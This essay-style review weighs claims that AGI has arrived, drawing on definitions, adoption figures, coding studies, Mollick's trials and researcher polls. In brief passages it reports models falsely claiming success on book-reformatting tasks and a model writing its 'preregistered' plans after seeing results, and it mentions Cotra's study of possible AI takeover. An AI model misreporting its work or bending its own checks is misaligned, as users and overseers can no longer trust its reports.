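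People who make this argument can also offer usefulness as evidence of generality in the ordinary sense. They must then assume that a system could not be useful for so many things unless it could handle a wide range of tasks itself. That assumption fails if users supply whatever the system lacks, or if the useful tasks are less varied than they look, for example because they are all forms of writing and coding.

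### "The ability to figure things out"

In Sequoia Capital's *2026*, the essay behind the firm's January claim, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang define AGI as "the ability to figure things out". They call this a functional definition, admit that it won't settle any philosophical debates, and say that as investors they care about effects in the real world. The ability has three ingredients:

- Knowledge, which a model gets from pre-training on large amounts of text. This made ChatGPT possible in 2022.
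- Reasoning, which uses extra computing time before the model answers. OpenAI's o1 model introduced it in late 2024.
- Iteration, which means trying something, noticing that it hasn't worked and trying something else. The essay credits this to Claude Code and other coding agents in the weeks before it appeared.

Their main example is a founder who asks an agent to find someone to lead developer relations, the job of winning over the programmers who might use a product. The person has to impress senior engineers and enjoy using Twitter. The agent searches LinkedIn by job title, but the hundreds of profiles it finds don't show who is good at the job. It then looks for conference talks on YouTube, keeps the speakers whose talks got a strong response, and checks their Twitter accounts. About a dozen have a real following.

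Next the agent looks for people who have been posting less often, which can be a sign that they are losing interest in their jobs. Three people are left. One has just announced a new role and another runs a company that has just raised money, so the agent drafts an email to the third, whose employer has recently laid off marketing staff. The whole search takes 31 minutes.

The agent changes its method when the first one fails, which is what the essay means by iteration. But the story ends with a draft email, so readers don't learn whether the woman replied or was a good candidate. Someone may post less on Twitter because they have a new baby, not because their job is dull. An experienced recruiter would know from earlier searches how often that signal misleads. The founder also can't see who the agent wrongly ruled out, because the shortlist has only one name.

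Sequoia Capital defines AGI by usefulness, as the ability to figure things out, but doesn't specify which things. If a few are enough, a chess program qualifies. If a system must figure out nearly everything a person can, this is the ordinary definition of AGI in plainer words, and showing that a system meets it takes the same evidence.

The essay does offer some evidence. Generally intelligent people can work alone for hours, correcting their own mistakes, and the essay claims that agents now can too. Yet it also says that agents can work reliably for about 30 minutes, and predicts that they will manage a full day's work by 2028. (METR's estimates have since risen faster than that, but they are for tasks that agents complete half the time, which is a lower standard than reliability.) The essay concedes that agents sometimes confidently take the wrong approach, but says that these failures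 are increasingly fixable, which is a reason to expect AGI soon rather than to think it is already here.

Another of its tests is whether you can hire an AI agent. It lists nine fields in which you supposedly can, including law, medicine and recruiting. In eight of them, the example is a specialist company's product for that field. This shows that AI is useful in many occupations, but not that any single system can do all these jobs. The general models underneath many such products are better evidence of that. Even then, the people who designed each product's harness around the model's known weaknesses did some of the figuring out.

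Taylor's *Stop Making Sense* quotes Peter Flint, who says "functional AGI" arrives when people stop checking the AI's work and start relying on it. But people stopped checking pocket calculators decades ago, so reliance without breadth can't be enough for AGI. People may also stop checking because they are busy, which isn't evidence of what the system can do.

### Minimum viable AGI

*AGI is Here*, a February 2026 LessWrong post, proposes a minimum standard for AGI. Its four criteria are based on what the author would have expected of AGI in 2018, before GPT-2. The system should be able to think, including in new ways; plan; achieve goals, including intermediate ones it sets itself; and "meaningfully attempt most tasks a human can". He thinks it is hard to deny that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 meet the first three. He considers the fourth debatable because they can't make a peanut butter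 sandwich, but he attributes that to their harnesses. He calls the result "minimum viable AGI", an AI just general enough to deserve the label.

His criteria describe abilities, so he treats the models' usefulness as evidence that they meet the criteria. He writes code with them every day and can delegate more to them than he would expect to delegate to a junior engineer. To conclude that they are AGI, he also needs the premise that the same is true for most other tasks.

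Several readers disputed that premise. One said that developers have designed these systems for coding more than for anything else, and that they are much less competent at other tasks. Another, who was trying to extract sections from books and reformat them, complained that the models ignored numbered instructions and reported success every time. He suggested that the author was mistaking "an LLM plus a LW user piloting it patiently" for AGI.

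The author's replies partly support this suggestion. He gives the model several hundred lines of standing instructions as well as a prompt of a few hundred words, and he often fills gaps in its work himself. He rightly answers that a junior engineer's work needs correcting too. But a junior engineer usually stops needing a correction after hearing it three times, whereas the author has to give the model his instructions again for each new task. Other readers suspected that the man with the books had chosen a weaker model or harness, so his experience may not show what the best systems could do.

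The word "attempt" also makes the fourth criterion easy to meet. A model that drafts an invalid will has attempted a lawyer's task. If a meaningful attempt has to be about as good as an ordinary person's, the criterion is close to Legg's minimal AGI, and a few weeks of coding can't show that a system meets it. One reader proposed a better test of whether the system can do most fully remote jobs that an average person could learn and that need only email or text. This test still measures usefulness, but it doesn't depend on a patient user.

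The author conceded that he wasn't trying to make a rigorous argument. He wrote the post because the state of AI alarmed him and he wanted other people to act.

### A new colleague in Slack

Anthropic's Claude Tag puts Claude into Slack, the workplace messaging program, where anyone in a channel can give it work. In July, Miessler (2026) wrote in *I Think AGI Just Happened* that he was 85% sure this product was AGI, which he defines as an AI system that can replace an average knowledge worker. In March he had predicted that a product that joined a team, took instructions from a manager and delivered results would appear in 2026 or 2027.

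Miessler defines general intelligence by usefulness, but he also gives a premise that would make usefulness evidence of it. He argues that even a basic office job consists of dozens or hundreds of odd little tasks, so a system that can do the job must be quite general. This is plausible, since someone who can handle an angry supplier, a broken spreadsheet and a double-booked room in one morning can probably handle the other problems that come up at work.

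Miessler's evidence that Claude Tag can do the job is the weaker part of his argument. He had read Anthropic's documentation and watched its webinar, and his central example is imaginary. In it, a manager asks Claude to read every email, document and meeting transcript left behind by Chris, a coordinator at the company for 13 years, and to schedule tasks that do his work better than he did. Claude reports that it has finished after 37 minutes. Miessler assumes that the replacement works, which is what he needs to show. Chris's records wouldn't include quarrels he settled in the corridor, and in the webinar Anthropic itself advised verifying Claude's results, so the manager would still have to do some of Chris's work.

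Miessler describes average workers as mostly carrying out other people's ideas. He thinks Claude won't match people any time soon at inventing products from a deep understanding of what customers need. Someone with a stricter definition of AGI could accept everything he says about Chris and still deny that Claude Tag qualifies.

Miessler claims that AGI came from an integration, connecting Claude to Slack, rather than from a new model. This makes sense if AGI means being able to replace a worker, because a model can't do a firm's work without access to the firm's files. But the integration made Claude's existing abilities easier to use without increasing the range of problems it could solve when given the right material. Todd considers the related claim that models already have the raw intelligence and lack only the right scaffolding. He answers that some of the gaps look like missing skills,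 and that even if only scaffolding is missing, AGI won't exist until someone builds that scaffolding.

Usefulness can also fall while intelligence rises. In *AI #197*, a newsletter from December 2026, Zvi judged that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the intelligence but had become less useful in many ways, and he still mostly used Claude Opus 5.5. If AGI meant a useful system, a more intelligent model could be further from AGI than a less intelligent one.

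### AGI as a kind of product

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that general intelligence is an outdated scientific idea, like phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things released. In her view, intelligence is a collection of separate abilities. 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* accepts much of this but replies that AGI still makes sense as a product. Word processing isn't a single ability either, but everyone knows what a word processor is, and word processors took over enough office typing that employers stopped hiring large numbers of typists. AGI would likewise cover enough intellectual tasks that employers would use it instead of paying people.

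This is purely a definition, and it openly replaces the question of intelligence with one about usefulness. It also sets a high bar, which the blog doesn't claim AI has met. Employers still pay people for a great deal of intellectual work. Defining AGI by usefulness doesn't settle whether we have it, because someone still has to say how useful it must be.

The comparison works less well for deciding which tasks to include. A typing pool had a fairly definite set of tasks. The reason for treating intellectual tasks as a package is that they tend to occur together, but often they do so because one person has to do them all. When software took over the typing, secretaries took on other work, as the blog notes. If AI takes over the reports and leaves people the negotiations, the package will have changed, and so will what a product must do to replace it.

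### Whether the rest matters

The argument's third premise is true for some people. The day after Astra's release, Bauschard wrote in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026) that the model had not been shown to match people across the full range of real life, but that this might matter little for education. He has a point, because if a model can write a good essay, homework essays no longer show what a pupil can do, whether or not the model is called generally intelligent.

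But if a teacher has no practical use for the distinction between AGI and what we have now, that justifies dropping the question of whether Astra is AGI, not answering yes. Bauschard himself called Astra "proto-AGI".

For other purposes, the abilities that AI systems still lack matter most. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, studies whether AI systems could take over the world. She watches for a self-sufficient AI population, which could keep its power stations running, build its own chips and keep copying itself if every human died. Today's systems clearly can't do this. She thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. A programmer who delegates his coding and a researcher who worries about extinction could agree on everything these systems can do now and still disagree about whether the missing abilities matter.

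The policy writer Dean Ball had claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 basically met OpenAI's definition of AGI. Cotra disagreed, partly because the model couldn't run a profitable vending machine. She thinks the missing abilities include learning on the job and flexible long-term memory, which also matter to ordinary employers. Their absence, in her view, explains why agents can beat experts at one-off tasks but fail more often at long, open-ended projects.

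### What the label adds

One reader of *AGI is Here* objects that "AGI" only has meaning in contrast to narrow AI. He argues that a system that is very useful for three important things is a good narrow system, and that calling it AGI adds no information. He is right about such a system, but Fable did far more than three kinds of things for Mollick. He also allows no exceptions, so a system that failed at only one computer task would still be narrow if typical people could do that task. Calling that system narrow isn't informative either, because it puts the system in the same category as a chess program.

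In *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, the novelist and programmer Sloan (2026) makes the best case for calling language models AGI by taking "general" in its ordinary sense. Earlier landmark systems did the one thing they were trained to do, whereas language models surprised their makers by doing a vast number of things. He dates AGI to OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3. He admits that the models' immediate generality differs from the "eventual generality of a diligent human", but proposes a rule that anyone who is distinguishing kinds of generality is already looking at AGI.

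The rule is too hasty. Legg's new employee has eventual generality, and a system without it is worth much less to an employer, however many things it can do on its first day.

Todd concedes that the label would draw attention to how much more general these systems are than earlier ones. But he calls it "rhetorically deflationary" because he worries people will conclude that AGI isn't very important.

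Sloan wants to deflate the goal of AGI by declaring it met. He thinks the industry benefits from a goal that keeps receding, since it can always ask for more money and electricity. If everyone agreed that the industry had succeeded, it would, in his view, have to answer for the technology it has delivered. *AGI is Here* instead expresses the hope that the label will frighten people into acting, while one of its readers fears that it will underwhelm them and that they will then ignore later warnings. Nobody offers evidence about how the public would react. In any case, the effects of using the label don't bear on whether a system deserves it.

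Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, would rather drop the term AGI. She compares it to a fuzzy cloud. From a distance, everyone could point towards it and mean roughly the same thing, but current systems are now inside it, meeting some definitions and falling well short of others. People used the term to predict a sharp change in the world, or to say that AI still had a long way to go. The idea of a minimum viable AGI isn't useful for either purpose. To predict such a change, she suggests naming the milestone that would bring it, such as fully automated AI research or AI as adaptable as a person.

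Forrester thinks the label has a practical use, and tells firms to write "competent AGI" on the whiteboard instead of "frontier model" and see whether their plans change. But Astra can do the same things under either name. A firm whose plans change has either learned something about Astra that it should already have known, or read more into "AGI" than Forrester's modest definition includes.

### Who moved the bar?

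Defenders of the label answer most of these objections by saying that critics raise the standard for intelligence whenever a machine meets it. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, Deni Ellis Béchard quotes a friend who thinks most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike or even superhuman. Béchard also cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who has argued that people downgrade an ability to something mechanical once a machine has it. Chess mattered less to debates about intelligence after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, and GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test got little news coverage.

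Sloan imagines taking the 2026 models back in time to the researchers who wrote the GPT-3 paper, and has no doubt they would say the models were obviously AGI. The researchers might well say so on the first afternoon, but after a month of trying to give the models a colleague's job, they might react more like Halperin did after his three hours with the playlists.

Critics are sometimes right to demand a harder test after a system passes one. Before 1997 it was reasonable to expect that a machine that could beat Kasparov could do much else, because people who play chess can. Deep Blue could only play chess, so chess turned out to be a bad test of general intelligence. A critic who drops a test should be able to name something that passing it was supposed to guarantee but the system still can't do; otherwise the critic is just protecting a conclusion.

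The standard for general intelligence has also dropped. Musser writes that the field used to redraw the boundary between people and machines after each advance to keep them apart, and that the leading AI companies are now trying to erase it. Marcus asked for intelligence that was "flexible and general", with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's. Eighteen months later, he accused Legg of asking for less. He warned against lowering standards so that technology companies could declare victory early.

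A definition published before the results came in is the best protection against raising or lowering the standard. Marcus and Forrester each have one. The four criteria in *AGI is Here* look like another, but the author wrote them in 2026, already knowing what the models could do, as what he would "probably" have said in 2018.

Defenders can also say that words mean whatever people use them to mean, so if enough people call Astra AGI, it will be AGI in the new sense of the word. This is correct as a claim about language, though in 2026 people still use the word in conflicting ways. But predictions about AGI in the old sense wouldn't automatically apply to AGI in the new sense. "Atom" comes from a Greek word for something that can't be cut. Physicists kept the name after they learned to split atoms, and nobody took it as proof that atoms were indivisible. Similarly, if "AGI" comes to mean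 systems like Astra, an employer who once read that AGI would be able to do almost any office job shouldn't dismiss her staff just because Astra is now called AGI.

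## What adoption at work does and does not show

Suppose an employer keeps her staff and gives each of them an AI agent. Within a year, the agents may contribute to almost everything the office produces. People who say AGI has arrived often point to this kind of workflow integration, the regular use of a system as one part of a person's or firm's work. Critics object that such integration is weak evidence of generality, because an office can depend completely on a tool that does very little by itself.

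Accountants, head teachers, biologists and wedding planners all use spreadsheets, and many offices would stop without them, but nobody concludes that spreadsheets are generally intelligent. A spreadsheet works for a wedding because the planner has already turned the wedding into rows and columns. She decides what to list, writes the formulas that the software calculates, and notices that 1,400 chairs should be 140.

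### How a tool can spread without being general

A limited tool can look general partly because users choose what to give it. A test at Anthropic shows how much that choice can matter. Staff picked 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. They showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

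Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the second result in a footnote and warns that the first is not a like-for-like comparison. A user who asks Claude for help only when stuck is like someone who sees the 64% but never the 20%.

Records of what people use AI for have the same weakness, because they leave out tasks that nobody thought worth trying. Anthropic (2026) studied conversations with Claude from November 2025 and found that Claude succeeded less often on longer tasks. The company also weighted each occupation's tasks by Claude's success rate and by their importance to the job, and this changed its estimates of which jobs AI could affect. Claude could still do large parts of some jobs, such as data entry.

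People also help the system, often without counting it as help. A solicitor who corrects one clause in every AI draft may say that the AI writes her contracts. Quattrociocchi and colleagues regard this dependence on human help as a central limitation of today's models.

Firms can rearrange work to suit an AI tool. For example, a firm might replace customers' rambling emails with a form that an AI agent can process. The agent may then handle every request without having become any better at understanding customers.

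A low price can make up for a lot of errors. One Useful Thing's *The twilight of the chatbots* reports an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone for 14 hours, at a cost of $251, and built a software package that would take people 2 to 17 weeks. If an engineer costs $3,000 a week (an invented figure), even two weeks of work costs $6,000. A firm could run the job 20 times for about $5,000, throw away 19 failures and still save money, provided it had a cheap way to tell which version worked, though it would not keep an engineer who failed that often. Epoch AI's result is good evidence that a model can do long software tasks alone, but a firm's decision to buy such a model would be much weaker evidence.

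Finally, a few skills are used in many jobs. Nurses and solicitors both write letters, so a system that could only write letters might have users in every occupation. In *Is Claude Code A False Positive?*, salsop similarly argues that because programs are text and the leading models learned from text, success at coding may be weak evidence of ability with video, robots or the physical world. This is a reasonable warning, but it underrates what code can do, since a model that programs well can make a video or control a machine by writing software for it.

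### How much adoption should change our minds

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these possibilities affect the argument from adoption. Suppose there is a 20% probability (odds of 1 to 4) that a system is general by some definition fixed in advance. Suppose also that a general system has a 90% chance of wide adoption, and that a system that isn't general has a 60% chance, because it can spread in the ways just described.

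Out of 100 such systems, 20 would be general, and 18 of those would be widely adopted. Of the other 80, 48 would also be widely adopted. So 18 of the 66 widely adopted systems would be general, and learning that a system is widely adopted raises the probability that it is general from 20% to 27%.

Now suppose that instead of looking at adoption, we test each system without help on tasks that nobody selected for it. A general system has an 80% chance of passing, and any other system has a 10% chance. Then 16 of the 20 general systems pass and so do 8 of the other 80, so 16 of the 24 systems that pass, or 67%, are general.

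Both results come from the same rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the system is general) / (chance of the evidence if it isn't).

Adoption multiplies the odds that a system is general by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Success without help on unselected tasks multiplies them by 0.8/0.1, or 8. Adoption is the weaker evidence here, even though a general system is more likely to be adopted than to succeed on such tasks, because systems that aren't general are often adopted too.

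The number most open to dispute is the 60% chance that a system without generality would spread this widely. Someone who put that chance at 10% would go from 20% to 69% confidence that current systems are generally intelligent on the evidence of adoption alone. The history of office software favours a figure above 10%, since email, search engines and spreadsheets all spread through nearly every workplace. The strength of the evidence also depends on what people use the system for. If ten firms use the same model to summarise meetings, the tenth adds almost no evidence beyond the first.

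### What the AI companies report about themselves

AI companies use their own models heavily. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its main codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

The figure counts lines of code, and it probably understates Claude's share of them, because Anthropic can't trace every line and some of the rest came from other automatic tools. But lines are a poor measure of how much work Claude took over. Anthropic itself says that the eightfold rise in the code each engineer merges almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

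A second measure more directly addresses who is doing the work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that by August Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Epoch AI designed the scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (AI works alone). At AL3, the AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the level called "leads", it can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, and none was at AL5.

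The 80% and the 26% don't conflict. If an engineer decides that a login page needs an extra security check, tells Claude how to build it, corrects it twice and approves the result, Claude may have written every line, but it didn't lead the work.

Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records for July and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. Even so, sampling tasks from the company's records is better than collecting success stories, which people choose because they went well.

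Adoption also varies greatly between workplaces. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that AI wrote 70% to 90% of Anthropic's code. It also cited a study in *Science* which found that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions it examined from American users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. In April 2025, Microsoft's chief executive said the figure for his company was about 30%. These figures cover different dates and kinds of code, so they can be compared only roughly. Still, most programmers could buy access to much the same models, so part of the difference probably comes from how people work rather than from what the models can do.

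According to an OpenAI figure reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the company's successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks still needed human intervention. Anyone who saw only the finished work might have credited it entirely to the agents. The figure alone doesn't show how much the interventions mattered, because an agent might have needed only permission to spend money, or it might have needed a person to rescue the task.

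The best evidence that AI can work independently is an experiment Anthropic published in April. The research problem was whether a weak AI model can usefully supervise the training of a stronger one. Results were scored by how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, at a computing cost of about $18,000.

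The agents proposed and designed every experiment themselves, which is much more than filling in code for an engineer. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. Scoring rules help research a great deal because they show after each attempt whether things are improving. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had no such score, and they gave up on their better ideas too early.

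### More code, a little more software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides figures from outside the AI companies. It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and three generations of coding tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, supervised agents edit code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents work on a task alone and return a proposed change.

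The researchers compared each developer who started using a tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. They used the earlier year because many people who seem not to use AI now may be using it privately. The table shows the combined effect of the tools at each stage of making software.

| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
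| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The comparison is slightly unfair, because only the first figure includes autonomous agents. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for these agents, which can't release software directly. With only autocomplete and supervised agents, commits rose by 140%, still far more than releases.

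Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to people. Someone still has to review the changes, decide what belongs in the product and get it ready for users. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. If AI multiplies the earlier output by A while human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage grows by the factor

(θA^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

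Here θ is how strongly the next stage depends on the earlier output, and σ is how easily that output can replace human effort. The researchers estimate that σ is about 0.25, which means replacement is difficult and ρ is −3. If θ were 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, 2.8 times as many commits would raise the next stage's output by 24%, and an unlimited supply would raise it by only 26%.

So a small rise in releases is very weak evidence of how well the AI writes code, since the stages after coding would hold back even a perfect programmer. It does suggest that AI was not doing much of that later work, either because it couldn't or because nobody asked it to.

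The later work can be demanding. To put an app in Apple's App Store, a developer has to describe accurately what the app does with people's data, meet security and accessibility standards, and pass human review. Stanford Law School's *When Claude Code Meets Apple's App Store* says that Claude Code is fast at the early stages but can't meet these requirements by itself, and that this "phase-specific competence" is not what "general" means in AGI. The article assesses the tool against a checklist and doesn't report a trial with a success rate, so it adds only a little support to the GitHub results.

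Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. Either many of the extra apps weren't very good, or people hadn't found them yet, and the data can't separate these explanations. The study leaves out software that firms write for their own use and has only indirect evidence about quality.

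McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of respondents reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37%. These percentages describe different groups, so they don't show that nearly every firm with agents makes money from them. Profit is also a poor test of what a tool can do. If every removal company buys a better van, customers may get cheaper moves while the companies earn no more than before.

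### What Mollick still did

Surveys rarely show how much of the work people did themselves. Mollick's trials of Fable 5.2 are more useful on this point because he reported his instructions, his complaints and where he stopped.

| Job | What Fable did | What Mollick did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A video to show off its abilities | Made it with code in one attempt | Wrote one prompt |
| Games for a small keyboard | Worked out how to control the keys and wrote six games | Chose the device and the goal |
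| A business earning $20,000 a year | Screened 22 ideas, planned one and produced sample issues | Set the target and ended the test before the business ran |
| A website based on Auden's course | Did the research, writing, design and code | Rejected two versions and objected to readings that ignored Auden's own views |
| A study of company filing fees | Chose the question, found the data and wrote the paper | Set the task and arranged an outside review by another AI |

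The first attempts are the best evidence in these trials because they show what Fable could do before Mollick corrected it. He liked the video and the games immediately, but not the website. Nobody knows whether the business would have worked. Mollick would have been impressed if his MBA students had produced the plan, but he doubted that the infrastructure it relied on would be as easy to build as the plan suggested. Fable estimated the business's chance of success at between 20% and 40%.

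The study shows why someone has to check finished work. It estimated that new company registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17% when the United Kingdom raised its fee from £12 to £50. Mollick thought the design was clever and the paper was close to a real contribution. But he had asked Fable to preregister the study, meaning to record the hypothesis and methods publicly in advance so that researchers can't adjust them to fit the results. Fable kept its plans inside the project and wrote some of them after seeing earlier results. The reviewing AI, GPT-6 Pro, twice found problems that needed fixing, and no human has fully checked the findings.

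One Useful Thing reports that Mollick spent less than an hour on the paper, which would have taken people months. But the time someone spends helping is a poor measure of how much the result depends on the help. A driving instructor may touch the brake only once in an hour-long lesson with a pupil who still can't drive alone.

Very short instructions can also carry important information. In One Useful Thing's *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, Mollick describes making games with an earlier Fable model from one prompt and a couple of follow-ups such as "make it better". Those three words indicate that the work isn't finished, but give no advice about game design. A program could send the same message a fixed number of times, whatever the model had produced. If the games came out just as good, Mollick's judgement about when to ask for more would not have mattered.

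Five jobs are too few to estimate a success rate, and Mollick, who has tested AI models for years, is much better than most people at choosing and describing tasks. Still, he tried to find out where the model would fail, and his jobs had little in common, so his trials are better evidence of breadth than a million daily Fable users would be.

### Breadth without retraining

The variety of jobs Mollick describes is also the best reply to the comparison with spreadsheets. In an April 2025 passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he considered the objection that calculators are also superhuman at some things and useless at others. He answered that AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks, including some it had no specific training for, though people often need expertise to find out where it works.

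A wedding planner has to translate her problem into formulas before she can use a spreadsheet, but she can describe it to Fable in ordinary words, and Fable does much of the translation itself. Mollick used it this way for a keyboard, a poetry course and a study of company law, and nobody retrained it in between.

Evidence from different fields can add up quickly. If success in each new field multiplies the odds by 1.5, as adoption did in the invented example, success in five fields would multiply them by about 7.6 and raise the probability from 20% to 65%, almost as far as the harder test did. But this calculation holds only if the successes are independent. If Fable succeeded in all five fields because each job mainly required searching for documents and writing code, the five successes together are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

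Success in one field can mislead people about what an AI system can do in others. A reader commenting on *AGI is Here* had thought that Claude Opus 4 was good at planning and at monitoring its own work, because it did both well when coding. But it became confused when he gave it problems even slightly outside its usual areas, and he concluded that its ability to monitor itself was specific to coding. Opus 4 is an old model now, but newer ones can be tested the same way. If their planning skill is general, they should also plan well in fields that have little to do with software.

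### Whether help disqualifies a system

Defenders can also say that needing support at work doesn't rule out general intelligence, because people need it too. Surgeons have nurses and novelists have editors. Anthropic's engineers also need reviewers. The company looked back at past failures of its claude.ai website and estimated that an automatic review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible.

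This reply refutes the requirement that a system work with no support at all. It also reveals a problem with counting interventions, which is that organisations often supervise people who don't need it. A bank may require two signatures on every large payment, including those by its chief executive, but this doesn't show that she can't manage money.

How much the support matters depends on which abilities it replaces. A manager who gives an agent a customer's address is supplying information that any employee would need, but if she has to tell it that the customer's angry email is more urgent than the newsletter, she is supplying some of the judgement. A fair test would be to give a person and an AI the same files, instructions and reviewer, then measure how much worse each does without the reviewer. That would distinguish a system that benefits from review, as people do, from one that relies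 on the reviewer to understand the task.

### Slow economic effects

Some critics use economic evidence to argue that current AI is not generally intelligent. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by no more than 0.66% over ten years. They also cite a 2025 finding that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns from AI, and call this finding "difficult to reconcile with claims of general intelligence".

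Acemoglu's figure is a forecast, so it can't show what current systems can do. The finding about returns predates the agents of 2026, and firms can take years to reorganise around a new technology. In Eastwood's article, Demirer says that the bottlenecks in software reflect ways of working designed before AI. He suggests making teams smaller and moving staff to the later stages where the delays now occur.

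In *The Shape of the Thing*, Mollick wrote in March that the latest models matched or beat experienced professionals 82% of the time on GDPval, but that remarkably little had changed in most organisations because they were only beginning to adopt AI. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan is much less impressed by benchmark scores, but he also thinks that AI's effect on work depends on more than its capability. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he argues that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work.

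Cost can slow adoption too. The education writer Stephen Downes, commenting on the One Useful Thing post about Fable 5.2, found Mollick's demonstration convincing but said he couldn't afford to use the model for more than a few minutes at a time. Since the obstacle is price, his not using Fable isn't evidence about how general the model is.

Slow adoption is weaker evidence against generality when firms have had little time to adapt, as an example with invented probabilities shows. The system in this example starts with a 20% probability of being general. If firms have had time to adapt, a general system might have a 90% chance of spreading widely and any other system a 60% chance, so a failure to spread would cut the probability of generality to about 6%. For a system released a few months ago, the chances might be 50% and 40%, and a failure to spread would lower the probability only to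 about 17%.

If adoption depends so much on budgets, habits and company rules that slow adoption can't disprove generality, then fast adoption can't prove it either. Someone who cites Anthropic's 80% as proof of AGI but dismisses McKinsey's 37% as the result of slow firms is applying two standards.

Firms' slowness to change also can't explain everything, because one person can publish an app without persuading a large organisation to change. People did publish more apps, but their total use has stayed flat. If it stays flat for several more years, when customers have had time to find the good ones, that will be stronger evidence that AI mostly failed to supply something that popular software needs.

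### Observations that would tell us more

Better evidence would come from testing AI on tasks chosen without regard to how well it does them. Anthropic has already sorted thousands of its own tasks into 378 detailed categories. It could pick 100 categories at random, take one new task from each, and have Claude do it from start to finish in a copy of the company's systems. Experts could then compare Claude's results with employees' results on the same tasks, without knowing who had done the work. Unlike the current index, which records how Anthropic divides work between Claude and its staff, this test would measure what Claude can do on tasks that nobody selected for it.

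The testers would have to decide beforehand what counts as help. Claude should get the files and permissions a new employee would have and be free to ask questions an employee could reasonably ask. Nobody should tell it that its first draft is dull or that it has forgotten to record its hypothesis. A task that ends in a request for more instructions should count as unfinished if most employees could have completed it.

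Software and AI research are familiar fields for these models, so the test should also cover fields for which nobody has built a special product or harness. An agent might organise a small museum's archive from scanned letters, or plan a season of canal repairs. All the work could be done on a computer, so that a failure wouldn't simply reflect the lack of a body. It would help if the developers didn't know in advance which fields the testers would choose.

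Firms that already use agents could learn how much the agents depend on human support by withdrawing it for a while. On work where mistakes do little harm, reviewers could write down the corrections they would have made and leave the agent's version unchanged. After a month, the firm could compare the results with earlier ones. If almost nothing got worse, the reviews were mostly a precaution. If customers began to receive the wrong orders, the reviewers had been supplying an ability that the agent lacked. A spreadsheet would fail this test immediately because it needs people to enter the data.

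## What experts say when surveyed

Surveying AI researchers is much quicker than running trials like these, which take months. Many organisations have done such surveys, but they have mostly asked when AGI will arrive or which methods will produce it, and very few have asked whether it already exists.

### A poll that offered "already exists" as an answer

Cybernews, an online publication about computer security, polled 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, about a month after Astra's release. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, all the respondents had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including preprints. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Twenty-three respondents (22.3%)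 said AGI already exists. Another 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, while 3.9% thought nobody could ever build it.

If these researchers were a random sample of their field, the true share who think AGI exists would probably be between 15% and 31%. But people with strong views may be more likely to answer an online poll about the dangers of AI, so the real uncertainty is larger.

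Some of the answers are also inconsistent. When Cybernews asked what it would take to reach AGI, 54 researchers said a fundamental breakthrough, 27 said current methods might be enough, and 20 said current methods were enough. But 23 had said that AGI already exists, which implies that current methods are enough. At least three of them must have answered the question about methods differently, perhaps because they were thinking of a more reliable kind of AGI than the one they believe exists.

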